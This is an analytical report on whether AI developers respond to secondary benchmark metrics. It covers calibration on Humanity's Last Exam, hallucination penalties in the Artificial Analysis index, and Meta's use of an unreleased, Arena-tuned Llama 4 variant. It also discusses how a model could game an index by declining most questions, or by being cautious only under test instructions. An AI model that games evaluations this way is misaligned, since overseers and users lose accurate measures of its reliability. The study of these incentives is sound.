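Humanity's Last Exam allows a more direct comparison because it has included a secondary metric, calibration error, alongside accuracy from the start. The non-profit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI assembled its 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 experts. For each question, the model gives an answer and states its confidence in it, from 0 to 100 percent. A program groups answers with similar confidence, then compares the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that were correct. The calibration error is the root mean square of these gaps, weighted by group size. It is zero when a model's confidence matches its accuracy at every level, so that, for example, the model is right on half the questions where it claims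 50 percent confidence.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models and found accuracy of 2.7 to 13.4 percent and calibration error of 73 to 89 percent. The models almost always gave wrong answers with high confidence. In November 2026, the top entry on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard had an accuracy of 54.8 percent and a calibration error of 39 percent. The operators rank models by accuracy, though they describe calibration error as an important metric.

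Calibration error falls when accuracy rises, even if developers do nothing to improve calibration, so the large improvements in both metrics don't show that developers are paying attention to the secondary one. Suppose a model always states 92 percent confidence. If it is right 3 percent of the time, its calibration error is 89 percentage points. If a better version is right 41 percent of the time and still states 92 percent confidence, the error drops to 51 points.

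Adding the two metrics gives a rough check for this. The sum equals a model's average stated confidence if the model is overconfident by the same amount at every confidence level, and is otherwise an upper limit on that average. The table shows the sum for two models from Phan and colleagues' paper and five from Scale's leaderboard, with the names as listed in Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam* in May 2026.

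| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7 | 89 | 92 |
| o1 | 8.0 | 83 | 91 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 | 91 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6 | 50 | 91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4 | 51 | 97 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3 | 38 | 82 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2 | 47 | 83 |

From GPT-4o to Muse Spark, accuracy rises by 38 points and the sum of accuracy and calibration error hardly changes, so greater accuracy alone could account for nearly all of the improvement in calibration. GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 do seem to have been somewhat less confident. The clearest exception is another entry on Scale Labs' leaderboard, with an accuracy of 46.5 percent and a calibration error of only 20, so its average confidence can't have been much above 67 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has almost the same accuracy but a calibration error of 51. Scale treats models as tied when their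 margins of error overlap, so these two share second place despite their difference in calibration.

This is roughly what one would expect if developers worked on accuracy and let calibration follow. But they may also have had reason to ignore calibration error, which is a poor measure of hallucination. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that always stated 0 percent confidence would have a perfect calibration error of zero if it got every question wrong. If it got every question right, it would have the worst possible error, 100 percent, without ever hallucinating.

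Results from a different test also suggest that calibration doesn't improve as steadily as accuracy. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished questions and scored them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a model's stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Larger models and those that reasoned for longer generally did better, but newer models did not always do better.

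Researchers do report the secondary metric, calibration error. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected edition of the exam, gives it alongside accuracy for eight recent models from six developers. On Scale's own leaderboard, two of the 55 entries have an accuracy score but no calibration error, and one of them, Claude Sonnet 5.5, was marked as new in November 2026. Two missing figures prove little, and they reflect the operator's decisions. Launch announcements would be a better test of developers, who choose which of the two figures to include.

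### Objections to the guessing argument

The most fundamental objection is that scoring has little to do with hallucination. In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue that hallucination results from the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. A transformer continues text according to statistical associations between words. In their view, it has no representation of what it knows, so it can't tell when to abstain, and rewarding abstention only teaches it to produce the words "I don't know" in certain contexts. They conclude that only an outside system that checks claims against a store of facts can eliminate hallucination.

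Kalai and colleagues agree that pretraining produces errors whatever the later incentives. But GPT-5-mini's results on SimpleQA are evidence against the claim that a model can't tell when to abstain. When it was free to abstain, it answered 37 percent of the questions and got 43 percent of those right. When the instructions made it guess, it answered another 62 percent of the questions, but its correct answers rose by only 5.8 percentage points, about 9 percent of the extra attempts. It had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have got wrong, which reduced its false answers whether or not this counts as knowing the limits of its own knowledge.

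Training experiments show that rewarding a model for abstaining can reduce its errors, but can also make it withhold correct answers. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 point, and "I don't know" earned an amount that the researchers varied. When abstaining earned 0.3 points, guessing had the higher expected score only if the chance of being right was above 65 percent. Under this rule, Qwen-3-4B's wrong answers fell from 32.5 to 10.3 percent, but its correct answers also fell, from 67.5 to 48 percent. Abstaining on the same number of questions at random would have left about 40 percent right and 19 percent wrong, so the model chose when to abstain better than chance, but far from precisely. The same reward made the other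 model, Granite-3.3-2B, abstain on every question. The test had only about 100 questions, so the percentages are imprecise.

There is also some evidence that right-or-wrong rewards make the problem worse. Ravikumar cites an experiment in which reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems made a model more likely to try to use software tools it didn't have, even though the training involved no tools. In another study he cites, training models to reason made them 24 percent worse at abstaining, averaged across two pairs of models. Ravikumar thinks changing the benchmarks is necessary but not sufficient. It would affect which models companies release, but it would affect training only where developers also train on the benchmark. How a model should behave in a hospital or a law firm would remain a separate decision.

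A second objection, which Kalai and colleagues raise themselves, is that users rarely say how bad a wrong answer would be, so a test with stated penalties is less like ordinary use than a test without them. This is a weakness of open rubrics because a developer could train a model that obeys stated penalties perfectly but still guesses when a question states none, and nearly all users' questions state none. Kalai and colleagues suggest that benchmarks could also hide the rule and set penalties to suit each question, though they concede that the harm of a wrong answer would be hard to assess.

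Alternatively, the company that deploys a model could state the stakes on its users' behalf. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tried this with existing models, without any further training. Their prompt offered 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. It also asked the model for its confidence and included some general principles about honesty. They compared this with a plain request to answer and with simple permission to say "I don't know", on questions about obscure facts. GPT-5 mini gave these results:

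| Prompt | Questions answered | Wrong, as a share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 97% | 53% |
| Permission to say "I don't know" | 29% | 22% |
| Stated payoffs | 56% | 36% |

Giving the model permission to abstain, without stating payoffs, reduced errors the most, but it also made the model withhold more than half of the answers it would have got right. With stated payoffs, it withheld about a fifth of those answers. A small Llama model with permission to abstain answered almost no questions. For GPT-5 mini, withholding the answers with the lowest stated confidence worked slightly better than stating the payoffs.

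The last objection is that models guess because of customers, not benchmarks. In an essay carried by ScienceAlert, Xing, an assistant professor, argues that users want a confident answer to any question, and that companies serving consumers have little reason to disappoint them. Xing adds that a model needs more computation to work out whether it is sure enough to answer. The consistency check in the *Nature* experiment, for example, needs two answers and a comparison for every question.

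If Xing is right, accuracy leaderboards and customers both push developers towards guessing, and changing the leaderboards would remove only one of these pressures. The models that companies have released are mixed evidence for this. OpenAI sold a model that declined to answer half of the questions on SimpleQA, and Claude Opus 4.5 declined about a third, so neither company can have thought that abstention would drive its customers away. Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate of the four models in the experiment, declined about 1 percent, and Google put its SimpleQA accuracy in the launch announcement.

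## A hallucination penalty inside the Artificial Analysis index

Humanity's Last Exam never counted calibration error towards its ranking, but Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, added a similar measure to the Intelligence Index, the composite index it uses to rank them. In November 2025 it launched AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that also records how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined to answer. It added this hallucination rate to the index in January 2026. If rankings influence developers, hallucination rates should have fallen faster after that. The change is close to a natural experiment, but a small one, with four major developers and no unaffected group for comparison.

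### Three metrics from one test

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original test, which has 6,000 short questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources. Models answer without web search or other tools, and are told that it is better to admit not knowing than to give a wrong answer.

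Another language model then classifies each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For a question that requires the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, the reference answer is 24.8. An answer of "25" is partially correct, and an answer of 28.0 is incorrect. A response that the model would need to check a source counts as not attempted.

If c is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly and i is the share it answers incorrectly, the three metrics are:

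- accuracy = c
- hallucination rate, H = i/(1 − c)
- net score = 100 × (c − i)

The net score gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for an incorrect one and 0 for anything else, so guessing raises the expected score only when the guess is more than 50 percent likely to be correct. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which announced the test, made the net score its headline metric and also reported accuracy and hallucination rate.

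The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to get right, not among all the answers it gave. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate at launch, 26 percent, but it answered only 16 percent of the questions correctly. It therefore gave about 22 wrong answers and 16 right ones per 100 questions.

Grok 4 and GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy in the paper, at 39 percent. Their hallucination rates were 64 and 81 percent, respectively, giving them net scores of about 0 and −10. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with a net score of 4.8, from 36 percent accuracy and a 48 percent hallucination rate. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a program that declined every question would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest that a later version could halve the penalty.

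### Weights in the Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of its Intelligence Index on October 27. The index has nine benchmarks in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. AA-Omniscience counts for 15 percent of the index, as do the benchmarks for long office projects, changes to open-source software, and scientific work at a command line. Most benchmarks contribute the percentage of tasks completed or questions answered correctly, but the office projects benchmark contributes a rescaled rating based partly on comparisons between pairs of submissions.

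The index includes accuracy and "non-hallucination", which is 1 − H, as separate components instead of using the net score. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported the January weights, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives the later ones. The last column shows what a model would gain by cutting its hallucination rate from 86 percent, GPT-5.5's rate in April 2026, to 10 percent.

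| Index version | In use from | Accuracy | Non-hallucination | Gain from cutting the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January 2026 | 6.25% | 6.25% | 4.8 points |
| 4.1 | June 2026 | 8% | 4% | 3.0 points |
| 4.2 and 4.3 | September 2026 | 10% | 5% | 3.8 points |
| 5.0 | October 2026 | 10% | 5% | 3.8 points |

A gain of 3.8 points is small on a scale of 100, but it is larger than the gaps between the top models. When version 5 launched, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 and GPT-6 Astra had 57. When version 4.0 launched, the top three models had 50, 49 and 48, according to The Decoder.

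### When a guess raises the index score

In version 5, AA-Omniscience contributes 10c + 5(1 − H) points. Suppose a model guesses at a question it would otherwise have declined, with a probability p of being right, and let that question be a small share s of the test. Expected accuracy rises by ps. The expected hallucination rate also rises, for two reasons. A wrong guess adds an error, while a right guess leaves the same number of errors among fewer failures. The total rise is about s(1 − p + pH)/(1 − c), so the guess pays if

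10p > 5(1 − p + pH)/(1 − c).

This simplifies to p > 1/(3 − 2c − H). The same threshold has applied since June 2026, because accuracy has since had twice the weight of non-hallucination. With the equal weights of version 4.0, the threshold is 1/(2 − c − H).

Unlike the threshold for the net score, these thresholds depend on how the model does on the rest of the test:

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Threshold, equal weights | Threshold, double weight on accuracy |
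|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 38% | 51% | 90% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 88% | a guess never pays | 96% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 86% | a guess never pays | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 11% | 77% | 58% |

Where guessing never raises a model's expected score, even an answer certain to be right would lower it. Out of 1,000 questions, Gemini 3 Pro would get about 540 right and 405 wrong. If it then correctly answered one question that it had previously declined, its accuracy would rise by 0.1 percentage points. But its 405 errors would now be out of 459 questions not answered correctly, instead of 460, so its hallucination rate would rise by about 0.19 points. With accuracy and hallucination rate weighted equally, its index score would fall.

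This is a flaw in the formula, but it also made the incentive to abstain stronger than a weight of 5 or 6 percent suggests. For a model like GPT-5.5, version 5 gives as much credit for replacing a wrong answer with "I don't know" as for replacing it with the right answer. In version 4.0, "I don't know" earned about 1.75 times as much as the right answer. Teaching a model to decline more questions is probably much easier than teaching it thousands of obscure facts, so a developer that cared about the index had an unusually easy way to gain points.

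A model that declines every question also scores well under the formula. In version 4.0 it would have earned the full 6.25 points for non-hallucination, while Gemini 3 Pro earned about 4.1 points on both components together. With the current weights it would earn 5 points, and GPT-5.5's figures would give it 6.4. In August 2026 MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1 percent. It is a tiny model that can't have known many of the answers, so it must have declined nearly all the questions.

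### Hallucination rates from November 2025 to November 2026

The next table shows results for successive models on the original 6,000 questions. The November figures come from Jackson and colleagues, and the January figures mostly from VentureBeat. Most later rows use Artificial Analysis's *AA-Omniscience* results page as it stood in March, April, August and September 2026. Where the page highlighted only accuracy and net score, the hallucination rate is calculated as (accuracy − net score)/(100 − accuracy). These calculated rates can be off by up to about four points because of rounding. The GPT-5.4 figures are approximate and come from AIGazine, a minor news site reporting Artificial Analysis's results.

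| Model | Measured | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Google** | | | | |
| Gemini 3 Pro | January 2026 | 54% | 88% | 40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March 2026 | 55% | 50% | 22 |
| **OpenAI** | | | | |
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | 39% | 81% | 49 |
| GPT-5.1 | January 2026 | 38% | 51% | 32 |
| GPT-5.4 | Spring 2026 | 50% | 89% | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 57% | 86% | 37 |
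| GPT-5.6 Sol | September 2026 | – | 92% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 4 points above Sol | 51% | – |
| **Anthropic** | | | | |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36% | 48% | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | January 2026 | 43% | 58% | 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 46% | 60% | 32 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 46% | 36% | 20 |
| Claude Opus 5 | August 2026 | 61% | 62% | 24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 67% | 73% | 24 |
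| **xAI** | | | | |
| Grok 4 | November 2025 | 39% | 64% | 39 |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | – | 22% | – |
| Grok 4.20 v2 | April 2026 | at most 32% | 17% | – |

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the questions with a set of 3,000, version 1.1, from which it had removed those that had become too easy. It doesn't treat scores on the two versions as directly comparable. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gave these results in early November:

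| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | at most 49% | 4% | 2 or more |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 11% | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 69% | 22 |

Claude Fable 5.1 has similar results in both tables, so the new questions are unlikely to explain much of the difference between Gemini's 50 percent in March and 4 percent in the autumn. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) also moved AA-Omniscience and two other benchmarks to a new grading model and found that most models' index scores shifted by less than a point.

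Google cut hallucination rates the most. Gemini 3.1 Pro, its first cut, gave about half as many wrong answers as Gemini 3 Pro with almost the same accuracy. At the January weights, the fall in the hallucination rate from 88 to 50 percent was worth 2.4 index points, more than the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and first place when version 4.0 launched. Gemini 4 Argon reached 4 percent, but with a larger loss of accuracy. Its net score was outside the top three, so it was no higher than 46, and its accuracy can't have been much above 49 percent. It must have declined, or answered only partially, about half of all the questions. Gemini 4 Carbon then answered more of them. Its hallucination rate rose to 11 percent, but the gain in accuracy added more to its index score than the higher rate took away.

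OpenAI went in the opposite direction for most of the year. GPT-5.1's hallucination rate of 51 percent was among the lowest before the index included the metric, but the three later models from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol had rates of 86 to 92 percent. At the January weights, the improvement in accuracy from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 added 1.2 index points, while the higher hallucination rate subtracted 2.2. A team concerned only with the index would have had good reason to lower the rate by then. OpenAI did so with GPT-6 Astra, which had a rate of 51 percent, down from 92, and higher accuracy (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The lower rate accounts for about 2 of the 6 points by which Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on the index.

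Anthropic's hallucination rate fell once, with Claude Opus 4.7, then rose well above its starting point. From Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Fable 5.1, however, wrong answers fell from 33 to 24 per 100 questions while accuracy rose from 43 to 67 percent, so the higher rate is not a clear failure of the incentive. The rate rose because Fable rarely declined the much smaller number of questions it couldn't answer correctly. Anthropic's models therefore improved greatly on the net score, the test's headline metric, while getting worse on the component included in the index. A user who asked both models the same 100 questions would almost certainly prefer Fable's answers.

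xAI's rate dropped from 64 to 17 percent by April. Grok 4.20 v2 was outside the top three on net score, though, and with so low a hallucination rate this puts its accuracy at 32 percent or less, below Grok 4's 39. It gave fewer false answers partly by giving fewer answers. Some smaller developers also reached low rates, including Xiaomi with 25 percent in April and Cohere with 14 percent by August.

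Hallucination rates fell at two of the four developers in the months after January 2026. At OpenAI they rose first and fell only in September, and at Anthropic they ended higher. This would be surprising if the change to the index had strongly influenced all four developers.

### Other explanations for the falls

Even for Google, the timing makes it hard to tell whether the index change had an effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro was on the results page about two months after the change, by which time Google had surely finished pretraining it. Google could still have changed how readily the model guesses in later training, and the nearly constant accuracy suggests that it did something like this. But AA-Omniscience had been public since mid-November, with 600 of its questions released to help developers, so Google may have begun working on hallucination as soon as it saw its results, whether or not the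 metric was going to affect its rank. The benchmark's release and the index change were too close together to tell which one Google was responding to.

GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released the week before AA-Omniscience came out, had a hallucination rate 30 points lower than GPT-5's. This drop was nearly as large as Google's first one, but it happened before anyone had published the metric. OpenAI employees had published their argument about guessing two months earlier, so the company may have been applying its own research. That research can't fully explain what followed, however, because OpenAI then released at least three models that guessed at nearly everything.

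Publicity is a more plausible explanation for Google's improvement. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* put the model's high hallucination rate in the headline, next to its first place on net score. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported that Google's smaller model had a rate of 91 percent and often invents answers. Google has commercial reasons to avoid that reputation because it sells a search engine and office software. If publicity did lead to the improvement, a secondary metric influenced a developer because journalists quoted it, which is evidence against the idea that only the ranked number matters. But the press also reported GPT-5.4's rate, and OpenAI's next models were hardly better.

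The metric's small weight might explain why OpenAI and Anthropic didn't respond more, because a developer could gain more index points from better office work or coding, which customers also pay for. But OpenAI's hallucination rates were very high in the spring, when non-hallucination counted for 6.25 percent of the index, and fell in September, when it counted for only 5 percent. Training takes months, so the September model may reflect a decision made in the spring, but that would make the high rates of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol harder to explain. By the autumn, AA-Omniscience also counted towards six industry rankings, including law, finance and healthcare, which Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* page lists. This gave developers a reason to improve on it beyond its weight in the main index.

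Accuracy and non-hallucination had the same weight in the index from January to June. But at OpenAI and Anthropic, accuracy rose substantially over the year, while hallucination rates went up and down. Larger models tend to know more facts whatever their developers are aiming for, so accuracy benefited from scale in a way that abstention did not.

Developers seem unlikely to have gamed the questions themselves. Artificial Analysis (2026) keeps most of them private to prevent this, and across 86 models the scores on public and private questions in version 1.1 were almost identical. A developer could still train a model to be cautious when the instructions ask for caution, as they do in this test, without making it more cautious in ordinary conversation. The low rates of the newest Gemini models may therefore overstate the improvement users experience.

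Results from Humanity's Last Exam hint at this. Of the seven models compared earlier, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which roughly halved Google's hallucination rate, probably stated the highest confidence in its answers. GPT-5.4 Pro probably stated the lowest, although GPT-5.4 had one of the worst hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience. We would expect the Google result if the company had worked on the ranked metric without making the model better at judging its own knowledge. But Humanity's Last Exam asks for an answer to every question, so training a model to abstain might not show up there.

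Launch announcements could show whether developers valued the metric enough to advertise it. Anthropic included Claude Opus 4.6's net score in a system card. It is unclear whether Google and OpenAI promoted the lower hallucination rates of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra at launch.

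## Human votes on Chatbot Arena and the Llama 4 release

Developers advertise their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on answers from anonymous models. The Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and later became a company called LMArena, now Arena. When Meta announced its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it cited an Arena rating that belonged to a different version from the one it released.

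### From votes to ratings

A visitor to the Arena types a request, reads two answers without knowing which models wrote them, and votes for the better one or for a tie. Ranking models by their share of wins would favour those that happened to face weak opponents. The Arena avoids this by using the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 method for estimating strength from pairwise results. Each AI model has a rating R, and the chance that one beats another depends only on the difference between their ratings:

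P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

If A's rating is 100 points higher than B's, A should win 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)), or 64 percent, of the votes, ignoring ties. With a 10-point lead, A should win only 51.4 percent.

A program finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. Suppose model A wins 64 of 100 votes against model B, and B wins 64 of 100 against model C. The best fit puts A 100 points above B and 200 above C, and predicts that A would beat C 76 percent of the time, even if nobody has compared them. If people do compare them and A wins only 70 percent, the program finds the ratings that best fit all three results. The Arena now also corrects its text ratings for the length and formatting of answers.

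The top models' scores are close together. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first-ranked model in March 2026 beat the 20th only 58 percent of the time. That is a gap of 56 points, or about 3 points per place, so a developer can climb several places with a very small improvement or a little luck.

### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. In its announcement, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's page *llama 4*, Meta claimed a best-in-class ratio of performance to cost and cited an Arena rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". The Verge Today's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming* reports that this rating put Maverick second, above OpenAI's GPT-4o and just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

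Meta acknowledged in the fine print that the experimental version was not the one it had released. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reported that Meta had labelled the experimental version as optimized for conversation. The announcement therefore combined the released model's cost with the experimental version's rating. How Meta tuned the experimental version is unclear. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* suggested that voters may have liked its detailed, well-structured answers, and said several testers found that Maverick performed very differently outside the Arena.

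Within days, the Arena responded in a statement that Willison (2025) quoted on April 8. It said that Meta had not followed the Arena's policy as it expects developers to, and that Meta should have stated plainly that it had customized this version to suit human preferences. The Arena published more than 2,000 head-to-head results, promised to change its rules, and added the released version to the site. Wiggers reported in *Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks below older rival AI models* that the released version ranked below GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

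A Meta executive denied that the company had manipulated Llama 4 to raise its benchmark scores, according to Neowin's *llama 4 maverick*. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, blamed differences between cloud services for people's trouble reproducing the model's results, according to Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*. Those differences may explain some of the poor results elsewhere, but not the two different Arena ratings, since Meta had said it submitted a different version to Arena.

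In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit", as quoted in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. He said the team had raised its scores by choosing a different model for each benchmark, and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved". Meta then reorganised its AI work around a new laboratory under Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI. LeCun was not a neutral witness, since he was leaving to start his own company and disagreed with Meta's focus on language models, but his account fits what Meta had already disclosed about the Arena.

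Meta could have released the version that voters liked best. It presumably preferred the one it released for other purposes, such as coding or cheaper answers, and treated the Arena rating as a separate goal. This makes Llama 4 the clearest case so far of a developer optimizing for a headline metric. It is weaker evidence that developers neglect secondary metrics, because LeCun described the same practice on several benchmarks, each with its own headline score. The episode damaged Meta's reputation, and Zuckerberg lost confidence in the team, so other developers had reason not to copy the practice, at least where outsiders could easily compare the two versions.

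### Private variants and vote data

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, published in late April 2025, a few weeks after Llama 4, helps explain how a company could find a version of its model that voters liked. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, a developer with its own models on the Arena, and others worked at universities and non-profit groups. They began investigating after one of Cohere's open models seemed to appear in fewer comparisons than its proprietary rivals. The researchers had a commercial interest in the result, but they disclosed it and explained their methods. The study later appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

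"The Leaderboard Illusion" analyzed 2 million comparisons of 243 models from 42 developers, made between January 2024 and April 2025. It also used about 5,800 comparisons collected from January to March 2025 to find private variants, which are unreleased models that the Arena showed under code names. These comparisons included the models' answers about their identity. The paper traced 27 private variants to Meta, all in the month before Llama 4's release, and 10 to Google. Meta had another 16 on the Arena's leaderboard for models that interpret images. The small developer Reka had one, and academic laboratories had none.

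*The Leaderboard Illusion* does not give the ratings of these variants, because the Arena shared them only with the developers. It therefore shows that Meta could have chosen the highest-rated of 27, but not that it did. It also cites a week in November 2024 when a Gemini model took first place on the 14th, a GPT-4o model on the 20th and another Gemini model on the 21st. Google is unlikely to have developed a new model from scratch in a week, so it had probably been testing several at once.

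Private variants also bring in data, because a developer that runs its model on its own servers receives every request the Arena sends to that model. Cohere's share of the requests rose from 5.9 percent with one variant to 19.4 percent with three. Over the whole period, OpenAI received an estimated 20.4 percent of the Arena's data and Google 19.2 percent. Together with Meta and Anthropic, they received 62.8 percent, about 68 times the combined share of the Allen Institute for AI, Stanford, Princeton and Berkeley. These shares partly reflect how often the Arena showed each model. A single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34 percent of a day's comparisons, while Reka's highest daily figure was 3.3 percent.

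Such data could help a developer prepare for future votes because many requests recur. Of the requests Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3 percent appeared again word for word in January, or 9 percent counting near-duplicates. To estimate how much a developer could gain, the researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model, varying only the share of Arena data. They tested the models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena users, where GPT-4o judged each model's answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

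| Arena data in the training mix | Wins on ArenaHard | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112 percent in relative terms. If human voters had judged the answers the same way, the improvement would have been worth about 205 rating points, but the judge was a language model, which may favor different things. The researchers conclude from the MMLU results that the gains are specific to the Arena. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one test, since a little training on conversations would not be expected to teach a model many new academic facts. Arena data may also have made the model better at answering ordinary requests, which would benefit users.

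Finally, the researchers submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B without telling the Arena that they were the same. One received a rating of 1069 and the other 1052, with four models in between. They also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, which received 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. The margins of error on the identical copies imply a standard error of about 11 points for each rating, so the 17-point difference between them could easily be chance. The 38-point difference between the two 32B versions is about 2.2 standard errors, so voters probably preferred the higher-rated one.

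### The best of 27 noisy ratings

Because of the winner's curse, private testing can inflate a rating even if all the variants are equally good.

Suppose Meta's 27 variants had the same true strength, and the errors in their ratings were independent and normally distributed. The probability that all 27 ratings fall less than x standard errors above the true value is Φ(x)²⁷, where Φ(x) is the probability for one rating. This probability is one half when Φ(x) is 0.975, which corresponds to x = 1.95. The highest rating therefore has a median of 1.95 standard errors above the true value and a mean of 2.00.

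When a model is evenly matched with its opponents, a win rate estimated from n votes has a standard error of 50/√n percentage points. Each percentage point corresponds to about 7 rating points, so the standard error of the rating is about 347/√n points if the opponents' ratings are treated as known.

| Votes per variant | Standard error | Expected inflation, best of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 points | 22 points |
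| 3,000 | 6 points | 13 points |
| 10,000 | 3.5 points | 7 points |

A gain of 13 points raises the chance of winning a vote by less than 2 percentage points. But the top 20 models in March 2026 were typically 3 points apart, so the same gain would lift a model about four places. A 13-point gain is probably too small to explain the difference between the two versions of Maverick, which must have come mostly from how they answered.

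The researchers' simulation gave much larger gains. The paper reports about 100 points from testing 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. Gains that large would require the variants' ratings to have standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points, respectively. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the simulation, the Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread themselves and had confused luck with real differences between variants. Using a simulation based on its own votes, it estimated a gain of about 11 points from testing 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each. The simple formula above gives 14, so the Arena's figure is plausible and the larger ones can't come from luck alone.

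Private testing is more useful to a developer when the variants differ in strength, as real ones do. Suppose the true strengths of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each variant receives 3,000 votes. The highest rating will then be about 42 points above the average true strength. On average, about 38 of those points reflect voters' real preference for that variant, and only 4 are luck. The Arena says a good benchmark should help developers find their best models. This is a fair defence if voters' preferences are a good guide to quality and the developer releases the variant it found, but Meta did not release the variant it advertised. A developer that submits only one model also misses out on those 38 points, even if it could have built equally good variants.

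### The Arena's reply and its later rules

The Arena answered the study's other claims in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said, correctly, that the ratings of the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so they were no evidence of a fault. But the researchers' point was that a developer can submit two copies and keep whichever happens to score higher. The Arena also said, correctly, that the training experiment measured performance on a fixed set of requests judged by a language model, not on the Arena itself. Nobody outside the companies therefore knows how much training on Arena data raises a model's Arena rating.

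The Arena accused the researchers of leaving out models such as Llama when they reported that open models received 8.8 percent of its data. Its own figure was 40.9 percent. The published paper attributes 29.7 percent to open-weight models and 8.9 percent to fully open-source ones, whose developers release more than the weights. These add up to 38.6 percent, close to the Arena's figure, so this dispute was mostly about definitions. But the two groups contain 124 models, which together received slightly less data than OpenAI and Google combined.

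The Arena denied favouring large companies. It said that any developer could submit as many variants as its systems could handle, and that Cohere had tested nine since January, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. If so, OpenAI's large share of the data came more from how often the Arena showed its models than from private testing. The Arena confirmed that it shows the best models more often, to make the site more pleasant to use. This gives the developers of those models more data, which may help them stay ahead.

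The Arena also denied having an unstated policy, citing the rules for testing unreleased models that it had published in March 2024. But in the same reply it promised to "explicitly state" in future that developers may test several variants, which suggests that the earlier rules did not make this clear. It also said it had only ever published results for publicly available models, but the experimental Maverick, which had held second place a few weeks earlier, seems to have been an exception.

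Ion Stoica, one of the Arena's founders, called the study's claims inaccurate, and Google DeepMind disputed some of its numbers, according to Particle.news' *LM Arena Defends Chatbot Arena Benchmark Amid Transparency Concerns*.

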